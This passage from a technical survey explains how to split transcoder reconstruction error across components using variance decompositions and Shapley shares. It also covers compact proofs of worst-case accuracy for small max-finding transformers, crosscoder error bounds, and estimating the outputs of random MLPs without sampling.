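Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, study the general version of the second row. It rests on the law of total variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

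The first term is the variance of the best prediction of $Y$ from $X$, and the second is the variance that remains once $X$ is known. Applying the law to the remainder with another variable splits it further. The identity holds for any order, but the shares depend on the order because each variable's share is only the variance it explains beyond the variables before it.

The main example concerns the quality of hospital care. If patients' social group comes before their clinical condition, the group's share includes differences in care that arise because some groups are sicker. If clinical condition comes first, the group's share covers only differences in care between patients in the same condition.

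Saarela and Karvanen also show that such a share has a causal meaning if the variables earlier in the order are enough to adjust for common causes of the variable and the outcome. This condition is a problem for transcoder errors measured on the original activations. An error at layer 5 doesn't cause the one at layer 9 there, because both result from the same text. Layer order is then only a convention. It is better justified when errors propagate, because an early error can then cause part of a later one.

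Orthogonal projection removes from one component everything that another can predict linearly, so the chosen order of the components determines which one gets the shared part. *FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) uses it for models that predict whether a borrower will default. The model's logit is the sum of a linear formula, which a loan officer can read, and the output of a neural network. Without a constraint, the network could absorb some of the linear effects and make the coefficients meaningless. *FINDR* therefore projects the network's internal features onto the space perpendicular to the formula's inputs, which makes the variances of the formula and the network's output add up to the variance of the logit.

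In a simulation with a linear signal, the readable formula accounted for 98% to 100% of the variance in the logit. When the researchers added curves and interactions to the signal, it accounted for only 44% to 56%. The variances added up equally well in both cases. Medina-Olivares and colleagues warn that orthogonality doesn't show that the remainder is small or that the readable part has captured the right structure.

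Averaging over all orders, a method named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, removes the dependence on order. It usually requires a lot of computation, but the calculation is short when the errors add and the third row's method gives the shares. Each pair's cross term goes to one error in half of the orders and to the other error in the rest, so the two share it equally. An error's share is then its covariance with the total, here 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The equal split is convenient, but it doesn't show which error caused the overlap. Rather than average, Saarela and Karvanen prefer to group variables that act in parallel and play a common role, and to report a single share for the group. Attention heads in the same layer might suit this approach.

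Shapley shares can be negative. Suppose errors 1 and 2 still have a correlation of 0.5, but each has a correlation of -0.8 with error 3. The total falls to 0.8, and the shares are 0.7, 0.7 and -0.6. The negative share means error 3 cancels more variance than it adds. Eliminating the third transcoder's error would raise the unexplained part from 0.8 to 3, or from about 3% of the output's variance to 10%. Replacing the negative share with zero would hide this cancellation, and the shares would no longer sum to the total. Aghilar and colleagues also keep negative values, because they can reveal components that substitute for one another.

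Leaving the cross terms unassigned seems the best default because it requires no arbitrary choice and readers can calculate the other rows from the covariance matrix. It is also the most robust to noise. The second row requires regressions, which can fit the data perfectly by chance when there are fewer prompts than components.

### Worst-case bounds from compact proofs

A variance describes typical behavior over a collection of texts. When the unexplained share is 20%, there can still be very large errors on a few prompts, and some safety questions are about those prompts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to replace such averages with guarantees. They used an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to grade explanations from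 any source, since a good explanation should give a tight bound with little computation.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head and no MLP blocks. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Proving a model's accuracy by brute force means running it on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

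The explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A shorter proof uses this to sort the inputs into far fewer groups. For each group, it sets the parts the explanation doesn't cover to the values that would harm the answer most, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation". If the model would still be right, it is right on every input in that group. Otherwise, the proof counts the whole group as wrong.

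One such proof needed about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. More compressed proofs, at about $2^{21}$ operations, guaranteed 70.2% at best. The version that used the bounds that took the least computation for two of the error terms guaranteed only 28.3%. The models' actual accuracy didn't change, so the whole decline comes from looser bounds.

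The head's attention scores show where the looseness comes from. They are the product of four matrices, and most of their structure is a single simple pattern. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and studied the product of what was left. In one model, two entries in the same row of this error matrix never differed by more than 1.85. That is about a quarter of the difference in score between neighboring numbers, so the error is small. But calculating it directly requires multiplying the matrices, which the shortest proofs have to avoid. The alternatives gave these upper bounds:

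| Method | Bound | Bound divided by true value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest row differences, after multiplying some of the matrices | 5.67 | 3 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 6 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 23 |
| Largest row differences, one matrix at a time | 97 | 52 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 1,477 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most by which it can lengthen a vector. Multiplying the four values gives the right answer only if the direction that each matrix lengthens most is also the one that the next matrix lengthens most. The leftover matrices aren't lined up like this, but a proof that uses only their sizes can't rule out that they are. The 30% limit for the three errors is similarly loose because it allows for correlations of 1. The problem is worse with matrices because the excess multiplies at every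 stage. (The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, takes less computation but gives even less information about direction.) In this model, switching from partly multiplied matrices to one matrix at a time reduced the guaranteed accuracy from 64% to 29%.

Bounds also become loose when a proof treats a shared source as two separate ones. Suppose one term is $k$ and another is $-k$, where $k$ can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always zero, but adding the lowest value of each gives 0 - 10 = -10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the shared part into one of the terms before finding the worst case. This is like treating the standard resistor as a separate input. Without this step, the best guarantee of their more compressed proofs fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

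Deeper networks add another source of looseness. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a proof based on a crosscoder, a network like an SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. If the reconstruction at layer $\ell-1$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$, the error at the next layer satisfies

$$\varepsilon_\ell\le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+t_\ell$$

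Here $t_\ell$ is the new error at layer $\ell$, and $K_\ell$ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. If every $K_\ell$ is 1 and each layer adds an error of 1, the bound after three layers is 3, and its square is 9, the same as with perfect correlation. If every $K_\ell$ is 2, the bound is 7 after three layers and 1,023 after ten, even if the layers magnify only a few directions and shrink the rest.

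The paper obtained informative bounds for single MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter language model, but not for the whole model. Part of the new error occurs because several features act on the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total input from features. An extra training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, so better explanations may tighten the bounds somewhat.

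Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees in favor of estimates of typical behavior. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this kind. It starts with the mean and covariance matrix of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running examples through the network. A weight matrix $W$ turns a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{\top}$, and a series approximation handles the activation functions. More accurate versions also track higher-order statistics, which describe departures from a normal distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method estimated the average output more efficiently than random sampling, in some cases by a factor of over 100.

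So far this works for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, and the theoretical guarantee holds on average over such networks. Training can correlate errors in ways that random weights don't. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of their four leftover matrices with random values of the same typical size, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real value of 1.85. An estimate that treated those entries as unrelated noise would have been about 30% too low, while the worst-case bound that took the least compute was more than a thousand times too high.
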